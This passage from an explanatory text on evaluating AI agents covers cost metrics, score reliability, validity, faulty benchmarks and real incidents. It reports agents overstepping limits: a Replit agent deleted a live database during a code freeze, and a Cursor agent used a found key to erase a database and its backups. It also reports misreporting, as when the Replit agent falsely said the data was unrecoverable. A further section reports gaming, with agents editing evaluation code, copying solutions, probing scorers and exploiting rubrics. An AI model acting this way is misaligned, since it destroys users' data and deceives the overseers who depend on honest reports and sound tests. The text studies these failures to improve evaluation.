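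A shop can set a deadline and report the share of requests that meet it. It should count only acceptable results, because otherwise an agent could improve its score by giving up quickly.

### Accuracy plotted against cost

Someone choosing among many agents can plot each one's accuracy against its cost. The Pareto dominance test for essay traits also applies here, and the agents that no other agent dominates form the Pareto frontier. Anyone who cares only about accuracy and cost can ignore the rest, but the choice among the agents on the frontier depends on how much an extra correct result is worth.

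Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (2025) shows these plots for a range of benchmarks. Its first study covered nine models and nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 per run. In most comparisons, setting a model to reason for longer cost more but did not raise its accuracy.

The lesson from the GDPx plot for late 2026 is similar. Every model on its frontier comes from OpenAI except the cheapest, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash. Fable 5.2 has the second-highest score but is not on the frontier, so some OpenAI model scored at least as well and cost no more. However, Kan and colleagues measured only the cost of running the models. Including the cost of review and repair could move some models onto or off the frontier.

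Mehta (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposes a framework called CLEAR, for cost, latency, efficacy, assurance and reliability. It condenses the plot into one number, cost-normalised accuracy:

$$\text{CNA} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{\text{cost per task in dollars}} \times 100.$$

On this measure, refund agent A scores 0.90/0.40 × 100, or 225, and agent B scores 700. B's score is about three times as high, although B costs the shop $1.70 more per task. Dividing by the cost of the run gives very cheap agents high scores almost regardless of how often they fail. For example, an agent that cost one cent per run and was right 10% of the time would score 1,000.

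CLEAR's other cost measure, cost per success, divides the total spent by the number of successful tasks. This includes the cost of failed attempts, but it also leaves out the cost of review and repair. It comes to 44 cents for A and 14 cents for B.

Mehta tested six agents on 300 business tasks. To measure consistency, Mehta ran 60 of the tasks ten times each and estimated pass^8, which Mehta calls pass@8.

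| Agent | Accuracy | Cost per task | CNA | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 74.1% | $5.12 | 14.5 | 61.2% |
| ReAct-GPT4 | 72.3% | $2.87 | 25.2 | 58.3% |
| Plan-Execute | 71.9% | $1.24 | 58.0 | 64.5% |
| Domain-Tuned | 70.3% | $0.27 | 260.4 | 72.8% |
| ToolFormer | 69.5% | $1.89 | 36.8 | 55.7% |
| ReAct-GPT-o3 | 68.7% | $0.31 | 221.6 | 52.1% |

The paper puts ReAct-GPT-o3, Plan-Execute and Domain-Tuned on the Pareto frontier, but its own figures don't support this. Domain-Tuned is cheaper, more accurate, faster, more consistent and better at following policy than ReAct-GPT-o3. Reflexion belongs on the frontier because it is the most accurate agent. On accuracy and cost, the frontier consists of the first four agents in the table.

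Other figures are doubtful too. Domain-Tuned's pass^8 is higher than its accuracy, but the chance of eight successes in a row can't exceed the chance of one. Easier tasks among the 60 that were repeated could explain this, but the paper doesn't report whether they were easier than the full 300. Its headline finding is that agents chosen for accuracy alone cost 4.4 to 10.8 times as much as cheaper alternatives, a range it also attributes to earlier work by the company Aisera. But in the paper's table, Reflexion costs 4.1 times as much as Plan-Execute, 16.5 times as much as ReAct-GPT-o3 and 19 times as much as Domain-Tuned.

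CLEAR can also combine its five dimensions in a weighted score, which rescales each agent's cost relative to the cheapest and most expensive agents in the comparison. If the cheapest scores 1 and the most expensive 0, Plan-Execute scores 0.80 for cost. Without Reflexion, the most expensive agent, Plan-Execute's score falls to 0.63, although its cost is unchanged. A shop could avoid this by using fixed limits, such as the $3 a clerk would cost.

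The combined score correlated at 0.83 with 15 experts' judgments of how ready the agents were for use, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. The difference shows that the experts cared about qualities other than accuracy. Nobody put the agents into production, so the study did not test Mehta's claim that the score predicts production success.

### Writer's eleven metrics

The software company Writer published a broader scheme in November 2025. AlShikh, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents*, define eleven metrics that are supposed to apply to any kind of work. Besides completion, speed and use of resources, they cover decision quality, autonomy, adaptability and return on investment. The formulas are simple, but several of them could mislead a buyer:

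| Quality | Formula or method | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Decision quality | Experts rate correctness (40%), completeness (30%), relevance (20%) and presentation (10%) | Other strengths can offset a serious error |
| Autonomy | 1 − human interventions ÷ steps | Extra steps raise the score, and asking for approval lowers it |
| Recovery | Tasks with a successful self-correction ÷ all multi-step tasks | An agent that never makes an error scores zero |
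| Adaptability | Success rate with a few examples − success rate with none | An agent that does well without examples has little to gain |
| Return on investment | (Value − cost) ÷ cost | The result depends on how the evaluator converts outcomes into dollars |

The autonomy formula would give a refund agent 0.80 if it consulted a clerk once in five steps, and 0.95 if it did so once in 20. The turnaround time measure excludes time the agent spends waiting for a person, which in the earlier example would leave out the 20 hours that matter most to the customer.

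AlShikh and colleagues used a program to simulate 3,000 task outcomes, 750 for each of four types of agent, without having any agent do the tasks. They gave each type an assumed average and spread on every metric, based on published research and expert advice. The program then adjusted for the difficulty of the field, such as law or marketing, and added random noise. It also simulated the human ratings. The paper's main result is that, in this simulation, the "Hybrid Agent" completed 88.8% of its tasks and gave the highest return on investment.

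The 88.8% therefore shows that the Hybrid Agent did well under the assumptions built into the simulation. For the ReAct Agent, the assumed completion rate was 82% and the simulation returned 79.3%. The paper's significance tests don't strengthen the result, because they only detect that the program used different settings for different agents. AlShikh and colleagues acknowledge that the framework still needs testing with real agents and evaluators.

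The assumptions are easy to see in the adaptability results. Examples raise the ReAct Agent's success rate by exactly 22 percentage points in all five fields. The Hybrid Agent gains exactly 27 points in every field except the two where that would have taken it above 100%.

The return on investment adds little information of its own. In marketing, the simulated business value is exactly $96 for each percentage point of the completion rate, whichever agent did the work. The published averages also don't support the claim that the Hybrid Agent won. Across the five fields, it returned an average of $35.79 in value per dollar spent, while an agent that relied more heavily on tools returned $36.11.

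## Testing whether the scores can be trusted

A shop that has scored its agent on conduct, recovery and value still has to decide how far to trust the scores. It can ask, in this order, whether repeating the evaluation would give the same result, whether the scores measure what the shop thinks they measure, and whether the agent could have raised them without doing better work.

### Variation among runs, judges and tasks

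Score reliability is how closely scores or rankings would match if someone repeated the evaluation under other acceptable conditions. It differs from agent reliability, which is how consistently the agent behaves. For example, an erratic agent can have a very stable average score over 1,000 runs.

Suppose the refund agent scores 0.82 one week and 0.78 the next. The agent may have handled the same requests differently, the judge may have graded the same behaviour differently, or the second week's requests may have been harder. To separate these causes, the shop can regrade the same trajectories to measure the judge's variation, and rerun the same tasks to measure the agent's.

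*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 voice agent systems through 213 simulated phone calls, five times each, and broke down the sources of variance in the scores for some of the systems. On the measures that a judge graded, differences between repeated runs of the same call accounted for 40.4 to 80.4% of the variance, and differences between the judge's repeated gradings accounted for 5.5 to 37.5%. The difficulty of the calls accounted for at most 47.3%.

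Bogavelli and colleagues conclude that the scores reflect the agents' behaviour and that noise from the judge is minimal. That is fair where the judge accounts for 5.5% of the variation but generous where it accounts for 37.5%. The judge's share covers only its disagreement with itself. A judge that passes the same false statement every time adds nothing to this share, so only a comparison with experts can expose the error. Some of the variation between runs also comes from the simulated caller. In a check on four systems, 12% of the calls had to be run again because the caller had made an error, usually by departing from its instructions.

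Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, found even less stability on longer work. Their coding agent had to find and operate a published scientific model, such as one that uses images to estimate how far away galaxies are. They ran each of 432 configurations five times on each of four tasks, varying the information given to the agent, its time limit, its underlying model and two other settings. In 42% of cases, the same configuration finished the task in some runs but not in others. This share ranged from 18% to 72% depending on the task.

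They also used a graded score, which measures how much of the gap between the language model alone and the scientific model the agent closed. If the language model alone scores 0.20 and the scientific model 0.70, an agent that reaches 0.60 has closed 80% of the gap. Among genuine attempts, meaning finished runs that clearly beat a trivial answer, differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in this score, and differences between repeated runs of the same configuration explained the other 53.9%.

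The 46.1% is also the reliability of a single run. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over $n$ runs:

$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}, \qquad \rho_5 = \frac{5 \times 0.461}{1 + 4 \times 0.461} \approx 0.81.$$

Three runs would give 0.72 and ten would give 0.90, which fits the advice of Wiedmann and colleagues to use about five. The number needed depends on how much the configurations differ. Theirs differed a lot, since some agents got a full recipe for the task and others got no help. A shop comparing two similar versions of its refund agent would need more runs, because the same noise would more easily hide a smaller difference.

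### Ranking models or complete systems

Scaffolds are another source of variation, and adding runs with the same scaffold does not reduce it. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, handles several sources at once. The evaluator first specifies what to rank, then treats as error only the variation that could change that ranking.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the method to 22 agent benchmarks. Suppose an evaluator wants to rank models, whatever scaffold they run in. With $t$ tasks and $s$ scaffolds, the reliability $R$ of the ranking is

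$$R = \frac{V_{\text{general}}}{V_{\text{general}} + \dfrac{V_{\text{task}}}{t} + \dfrac{V_{\text{scaffold}}}{s} + \dfrac{V_{\text{rest}}}{ts}}.$$

Here $V_{\text{general}}$ is the variance of the models' general ability. The model-by-task variance $V_{\text{task}}$ is large if different models do well on different tasks, and the model-by-scaffold variance $V_{\text{scaffold}}$ is large if different models suit different scaffolds. The residual $V_{\text{rest}}$ is all the other variance. The formula leaves out task difficulty that is the same for every model, because it lowers all the scores without changing their order.

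Suppose the four variances are 1, 1, 0.5 and 3.29. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 1/50 + 0.5/2 + 3.29/100} = \frac{1}{1.303} \approx 0.77.$$

Other designs give:

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.80 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.86 |

Doubling the tasks costs as many runs as doubling the scaffolds but achieves much less. Even unlimited tasks would leave the term 0.5/2 untouched.

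A shop that buys a complete system has an easier problem. If a model works especially well with the scaffold the shop will use, that is a real advantage of the system, so the scaffold variances move from the error to the numerator. Suppose scaffolds also differ in general quality, with variance 0.5, and from task to task, with variance 1. The reliability with 50 tasks is then

$$\frac{1 + 0.5 + 0.5}{2 + (1 + 1 + 3.29)/50} \approx 0.95.$$

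The real estimates show the same contrast. On the nine benchmarks of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models. Adding unlimited tasks would raise model reliability by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. A buyer who picks the top model on a leaderboard and then puts it in a different scaffold is therefore relying on the less reliable model scores.

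The low figures are uncertain because each of the nine benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the model rankings from two scaffolds match. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimate was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. The high figures for systems also call for caution, because they come from a mix of strong and weak candidates. If the variance among models in the example fell from 1 to 0.2, as it might among the leading models, reliability would fall from 0.77 to 0.40. The study also found absolute scores less reliable than rankings, which matters to a shop that requires a score of 0.70 before release.

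The study's outcomes were all pass or fail, so the numbers don't transfer directly to graded scores. The residual of 3.29 is π²/3, the fixed value that the study's statistical model uses for any yes-or-no result. For a graded score, the evaluator would have to estimate the residual from repeated runs. The same structure applies to graded scores, with an extra term for the judge. If one judge likes an agent's style more than other judges do, the agent gets that advantage on every task, and only more judges or expert grades can reduce it. In the first example, a model-by-judge variance of 0.2 would lower the reliability from 0.77 to 0.67 with one judge and 0.71 with two.

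Using more benchmarks helps when the aim is to rank models in general. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, while the full set costs more than $47,000. But a shop whose agent only handles refunds would gain little from tests of web browsing and scientific programming.

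### How many tasks and runs to use

For its own agent, the shop mostly has to choose between more tasks and more runs of each task. If scores vary between tasks with variance $\sigma_t^2$ and between runs of the same task with variance $\sigma_r^2$, the standard error of the average over $n_t$ tasks with $n_r$ runs each is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_t^2}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{n_t n_r}}.$$

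Suppose the shop can do 200 runs, and scores on a scale from 0 to 1 have a variance of 0.04 between tasks and 0.06 between repeated runs of the same task. Running 200 tasks once each gives a standard error of 0.022, while running 40 tasks five times each gives 0.036. New tasks are better than repeats for estimating the average score, because each one helps average out both the differences between tasks and the agent's randomness.

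The shop still needs repeated runs to find out how consistently the agent handles the same request. Repeated runs also make sense when a task costs much more to write than to run, as in the experiments of Wiedmann and colleagues. If the shop compares two versions of its agent, both should do the same tasks so that differences in difficulty largely cancel out.

Part of a large task set may be enough for routine checks. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, analysed 574 past runs of the benchmark for a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. An adaptive method that chose 200 questions, 38.5% of the full set, estimated the full score with an average error of 1.03 percentage points. The team instead adopted a fixed selection balanced by difficulty because it was simpler to operate. An error of one point is small enough to detect a serious decline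 but too large to show which of two versions is better when their scores differ by half a point. The error is also measured against the full benchmark's score, which could itself be misleading.

### Whether the score means what people take it to mean

A score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Validity is how well the evidence supports what people take a score to mean. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory for tests of people who work with AI. The researchers stress that validity applies to a particular interpretation and use of the scores, so the same test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. Scores on the refund test might be good evidence for choosing between two scaffolds but poor evidence for removing the clerk.

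One standard approach treats validation as an argument with four steps. For the shop, the first step is that the scores accurately reflect the agent's conversations, and the second is that they indicate how it would perform on similar test requests. The third is that performance on test requests carries over to real customers, and the fourth is that performance with real customers justifies letting the agent pay without a clerk. Checking the graders supports the first step and the studies of reliability support the second, but neither helps much with the third.

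The argument can fail because the test leaves out part of the job, such as customers who lie about their orders, or because the score depends on something irrelevant. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which faulty scoring made a model look worse than it was, including a bug that lowered the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one set of tasks by 16%. They also report that tool-use errors account for at least half of the failures on some benchmarks. If a tool in the test rejects a date format that the shop's real system accepts, the resulting failures don't show how the agent would handle refunds.

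Evaluators use three kinds of evidence for validity. The first is expert review of the test's content. *AlphaEval* (2026) builds its 94 tasks from the real requirements of seven companies, including their vague specifications and mixed file types. The best agent configuration averaged 64.41. The shop could take 100 random requests from last month and ask its clerks which ones are unlike anything in the test. This would find gaps in coverage, but it would not show that agents with higher scores serve customers better.

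The second kind is agreement with other measures of the same ability. Hardy and colleagues compared their adjusted estimates of model ability with four benchmarks they had left out of the analysis. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of benchmark scores. This suggests the adjustment removed some noise. However, three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, and their intervals are very wide. Benchmarks can also agree because they share a weakness, such as ignoring whether the agent told the truth.

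### Whether scores predict results in use

The third and most direct kind of evidence comes from checking whether the scores predict what happens after release. Few published studies do this for graded scores of agents.

*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) comes closest, though it concerns how much people engage with conversational assistants. A trained classifier predicts engagement from test sessions, and a rule converts the difference between two versions into a predicted change. The team freezes the rule before any customer sees the new version, then compares the prediction with a live experiment and reports predictions in the wrong direction separately. The design is sound because nobody can adjust the prediction after seeing the result. But engagement is a doubtful measure of good work, since a customer who has to explain her refund request three times engages more than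 one who gets her refund at once.

*CARE* (2026), a method for customer-service agents, measures something closer to value. A judge first grades every decision the agent makes in a set of simulated conversations, including its language and compliance with policy. A version that passes then serves some of the real customers while the current version serves the rest, and the company compares the two groups' satisfaction over the same period. The company also tracks how often the agent hands cases to staff, but only as a secondary measure, because a handover can be the right result. One comparison shows whether the new version is better, but testing whether the judge's grades predict satisfaction would take many versions, including some with poor grades.

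That last requirement is hard to meet, because companies rarely release versions that fail their tests. If every released version scored between 0.85 and 0.90, the scores might barely correlate with complaints, even if a version scoring 0.50 would have drawn far more. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues that the field should judge evaluations by their predictive validity, but acknowledges that its proposal is untested. It defines predictive validity as agreement between rankings on different sets of tasks, which is a weaker standard than predicting results with customers.

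Company practice may help explain the shortage of studies. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that in 75% of its case studies, teams evaluated their agents without a benchmark set, relying on live experiments, user feedback and monitoring. Those teams therefore have no test scores to compare with their results from use.

The shop could collect evidence about its scores without releasing a bad agent. Suppose its judge grades 500 real refunds, and over the next month 12 of the 400 customers with high-scoring conversations complain again (3%), compared with 15 of the 100 with low-scoring ones (15%). The scores would then reflect something that customers care about. The shop should also check whether the difference remains among refunds of similar difficulty, since hard cases may both score badly and lead to complaints.

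### Faulty tasks

Even a well-chosen set of tasks can contain wrong answer keys or unfair tests. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had failed at least some of the time over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks. Because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but those 82 tasks alone make up 16% of it.

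Some tests required details that the agent could not have worked out from the task. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Such faults favor models that have seen the original solution, and all the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the benchmark's fixes or task descriptions word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a parameter that the hidden tests needed and the software version that introduced it.

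OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but that benchmark turned out to have similar problems. The company withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026 (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents with access to the code then examined these, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In a separate review, five engineers looked at each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. The true number could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

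The audit found four kinds of fault:

- **Overly strict tests** require details that the task doesn't specify.
- **Incomplete instructions** leave out something the tests check.
- **Weak tests** let an incomplete fix pass.
- **Misleading instructions** point the agent towards the wrong behaviour.

Weak tests raise scores and the other three usually lower them, but evaluators can't assume that the errors cancel. The best pass rate on the 731 tasks had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. By the lower count, only 531 tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. According to the same review, about 30 tasks had weak tests. To pass the other broken tasks, the model must have met their hidden requirements, perhaps by a lucky guess or by remembering the original fix.

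Customer-service tests have the same problem: 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks are faulty. Kirgis and colleagues estimate that errors and ambiguities in the tasks understated the pass^5 of leading agents by nearly 50%. Pass^5 is especially sensitive to such faults because an agent fails a task if an ambiguous instruction misleads it in even one of five runs.

Reading failed runs is an easy way to find tasks that reject good work. *SENTINEL* (2026), a study of how to train customer-service agents, replayed 2,572 failed runs on banking tasks and compared the resulting databases with the answer keys. It found tasks that no correct agent could pass, because the key depended on something the policy and the customer's instructions left open. Failed runs can't reveal tests that accept bad work, so evaluators have to read some of the passing runs too.

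### Raising the score without better work

An agent can also score well on sound tasks for the wrong reasons. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that changed the evaluation code to report success. In August 2026, METR found that agents had tried to learn how an evaluation was scoring them.

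Rubrics create a subtler problem when developers use their scores to train an agent. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a judge grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the rubric rewards something easier than good work, the model will tend to learn that instead.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes an experiment with medical advice. The team trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on rubrics that add up points for separate criteria. The model's score on rubrics of this kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria that were never used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the advice to see a doctor in text.

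The team traced much of the fall to scoring by adding up points. It took 300 answers from the untrained model, changed one thing at a time, and graded them again. Naming an extra medical item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it. A model can therefore gain points by mentioning more things, even if it omits the most important advice.

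The trained answers were four times as long, but cutting them by 42% didn't change the physicians' score, so length alone doesn't explain the result. Changing how the points were combined helped more. The team grouped related criteria, gave credit only if an answer met every criterion in the group, and added conditions that would void a group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. A model trained this way scored 35.0 on the ordinary rubrics and 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, which recovers a little over a third of the loss.

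The experiment is limited because a language model applied the physicians' criteria and the answers were single replies from small models, not the work of agents. The untrained model's answers were cautious and met few of the ordinary criteria, so its score of 54.1 doesn't make it a good medical adviser. When other judges compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model in medicine but the trained one in writing and dialogue. Training on a rubric can therefore improve the work, but a rising score alone doesn't show whether it has.

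A better judge solves only part of the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a weak judge and with a strong one, then had three leading models check the grades. With the weak judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge often gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement or only implied what was required. But even with the strong judge, graders who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while graders who saw no rubric preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubric mostly rewarded completeness.

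The shop can mislead itself in a similar way without training anything. Suppose it tries 20 versions of the agent's instructions, each with a true score of 0.80, and measures each score with a standard error of 0.03. The best of the 20 will score about 0.86 on average, just by luck. If some versions also happen to exploit the rubric, for example by listing every policy condition whether or not it applies, choosing the highest score will favour those versions too.

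### Safeguards

Fresh tasks remove the effect of luck. If the shop runs the winning version on 100 new requests, its average should fall back towards 0.80. But fresh tasks won't expose a version that exploits the rubric or the judge if both stay the same, because the same trick will work on the new requests.

The shop therefore needs criteria that nobody uses to train or select the agent. It could hold back "tells the customer when the money will arrive" and "includes nothing the customer doesn't need". If the main score rises while these fall, the agent is probably learning the rubric instead of the job. A second judge can help locate the cause. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family to grade answers to unfamiliar questions. If only the training judge's scores rise, the model has learned to exploit that judge.

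Scoring each criterion separately also helps test whether the scores can be trusted. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that some parts of the score systematically fell during training while the total rose.

Expert audits can find problems that no criterion covers. A clerk could read pairs of conversations from the old and new versions, without seeing the scores or the rubric, and choose the one whose replies she would rather have sent. If she often prefers the old version despite its lower score, her reasons will show what the rubric lacks. The shop can then add the missing criterion. If it starts using her findings to choose the next version, it will need a new check, kept out of that choice.

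## What follows when agents are poorly evaluated

If a business skips these checks, its customers may be the first to find the agent's faults. The agent may break rules, keep people waiting or cost more than its work is worth. Public evidence is strongest for broken rules, because a wrong answer or a deleted database leaves a record that outsiders can examine.

### Broken rules

A weak evaluation can miss rule-breaking by never putting the agent in a situation where the rule matters. It can also check only the end state, so an agent that reaches the right result by breaking a rule still passes.

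In the best-documented case, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website in November 2022 about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy page, which the chatbot linked to, ruled out applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

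Comparing the chatbot's answers with the policy page, as in Cao and colleagues' policy-faithfulness check, could have exposed the error. But the ruling is weak evidence about today's agents. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so it may not have been a language model. The ruling also doesn't describe what testing, if any, the airline had done.

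New York City's chatbot for business owners, released in autumn 2023, gave bad advice on many subjects. Reporters tested it in 2024, and The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) summarises their findings. The chatbot told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. It also said shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and failed to give the correct minimum wage.

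These questions have known answers, so a lawyer could have written a test in a day or two. If one in five of the chatbot's answers was wrong, a ten-question test would have found at least one error about 89% of the time. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, accused the city of "rolling out software that is unproven without oversight", according to NYU Tandon's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

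Those two chatbots gave bad advice, but an agent with tools can cause damage directly. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying it out. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which prohibited any changes, and had told the agent not to proceed without approval. The agent then told him he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

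An evaluator could test for both faults by giving the agent a task during a freeze, making a query return nothing, and checking the log for writes. The evaluator could also compare what the agent tells the user about recovery with what the system can do. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is weak evidence of why it deleted the data, for the reasons given earlier about written reasoning.

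Similar reports continued in 2026. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a company's database in nine seconds in April. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) identifies the company as PocketOS and the agent as Cursor running on Claude Opus. By Smith's account, the agent found an access key in the code, used it to reach the live database, and deleted both the database and its backups. Both accounts are secondhand, and Mallett wrongly describes Cursor as an Anthropic product, so the details need some caution.

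Other cases are even less certain. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation about Claude Code from September. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, October 2026) describes a Swedish reality competition that had reportedly lost its final cut. In each case, a useful test would run the agent in a copy of the system, give it more access than its task needs, and record whether it uses the extra access.

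### What the law requires

The Air Canada ruling applied the ordinary negligence rule that a company must take reasonable care to give customers accurate information. It doesn't prescribe a test or a minimum score. The EU's AI Act is more specific, but its main testing duties do not apply yet.

Under the Act, providers must test a high-risk system before putting it into service. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 9* requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, so a provider can't choose a threshold after seeing the results. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to declare accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. High-risk systems must also perform consistently and withstand errors and faults as well as possible.

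These rules were due to cover many systems from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, days before the old deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the amendments also revise the requirements for monitoring systems after release.

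Since August 2026, transparency rules have required that customers be told when they are talking to an AI, but this disclosure is not evidence that the AI's answers are right. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must already evaluate them for systemic risks, but this duty doesn't cover individual agents, such as one that handles a shop's refunds.

Even in 2028, the high-risk rules would probably not cover a refund agent, an airline's fare chatbot or a coding assistant. Companies that use such agents will still depend mostly on general law, their contracts and their own judgment about how much testing is reasonable.

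### Delay

A pass-fail test usually doesn't measure time, so an agent that takes an hour gets the same mark as one that takes a minute. GPT-5 failed every timed task in Gaia2 largely because it was slow, and a buyer would not have learned this from an untimed test.

Published measurements of slow agents, such as the 45-minute average for Claude Fable 5.2, come mostly from benchmarks, where nobody is waiting, so they can't show how many customers gave up or how much work was held up while an agent was running.

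The incidents show a different kind of delay, the time it takes to undo an error. Moffatt applied for the reduced fare on 17 November 2022 and won the case almost 15 months later, although the chatbot had answered at once. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that the Swedish programme could not air. A response-time measure would have rated both systems as fast, so the evaluator needs to measure the end-to-end delay.

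### Wasted money and cancelled projects

Binary tests also hide loops, in which an agent repeats a failing step many times before it succeeds or gives up. Loops are expensive because the model normally rereads the whole conversation at every step. If each step adds $m$ tokens, the total that the model reads over $n$ steps is

$$m(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{m\,n(n+1)}{2}.$$

Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads all the accumulated text at every step, and reading costs $8 per million tokens. A 10-step run costs $0.88 to read, but a 40-step run costs $13.12, about 15 times as much for four times the steps. Providers often charge less for text that the model has recently read, so the real gap may be smaller.

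If 2% of runs take 40 steps and the rest take 10, the long runs use 23% of the reading budget, but the success rate and median cost would look normal. A shop can find the problem by reporting the most expensive 5% of runs and counting repeated calls with identical details. It could also stop every run at 20 steps, which would limit the reading cost to $3.36, and then check how many good refunds the limit interrupted.

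Even without a loop, a company that doesn't track cost might overspend by paying for longer reasoning that adds no accuracy, a common result on Princeton's leaderboard. That result is good evidence that waste is easy to overlook, but it doesn't show how much companies have wasted.

New York City reportedly spent nearly $600,000 building the foundations of its chatbot. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and listed it among possible savings, and the city had taken it down by 4 February. The $600,000 excludes the cost of running the chatbot, which is unclear. Some of its answers may have helped people, so the money was not necessarily all wasted.

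Cancellations on a larger scale are still mostly forecasts. In June 2025, the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. That deadline is more than a year away, and New York's decision can't confirm the forecast because it is a single case and involves a chatbot.

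A high cancellation rate would also be hard to interpret, because Gartner's percentage would count early and late cancellations equally. A company that tests an agent for a month, finds that it costs more than a clerk and stops has made good use of its evaluation, while one that takes two years to reach the same conclusion has wasted most of its money. A more useful figure is how much a company spent between the first sign that a project would fail and the decision to end it.

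### Whether better evaluation would have prevented the damage

An incident shows that a fault reached users. It doesn't show that nobody had tested the system, or that a better test would have stopped the release. For most of the cases above, another safeguard might have worked at least as well:

| Case | Test that could have exposed the fault | Other safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Compare answers with the written policy | Have staff confirm promises about refunds |
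| New York City | Ask legal questions with known answers | Take the chatbot down after the first reports |
| Replit | Check for changes during a freeze | Keep the agent away from the live database |
| PocketOS | Leave a spare access key in a test copy | Limit what each key can do and store backups elsewhere |

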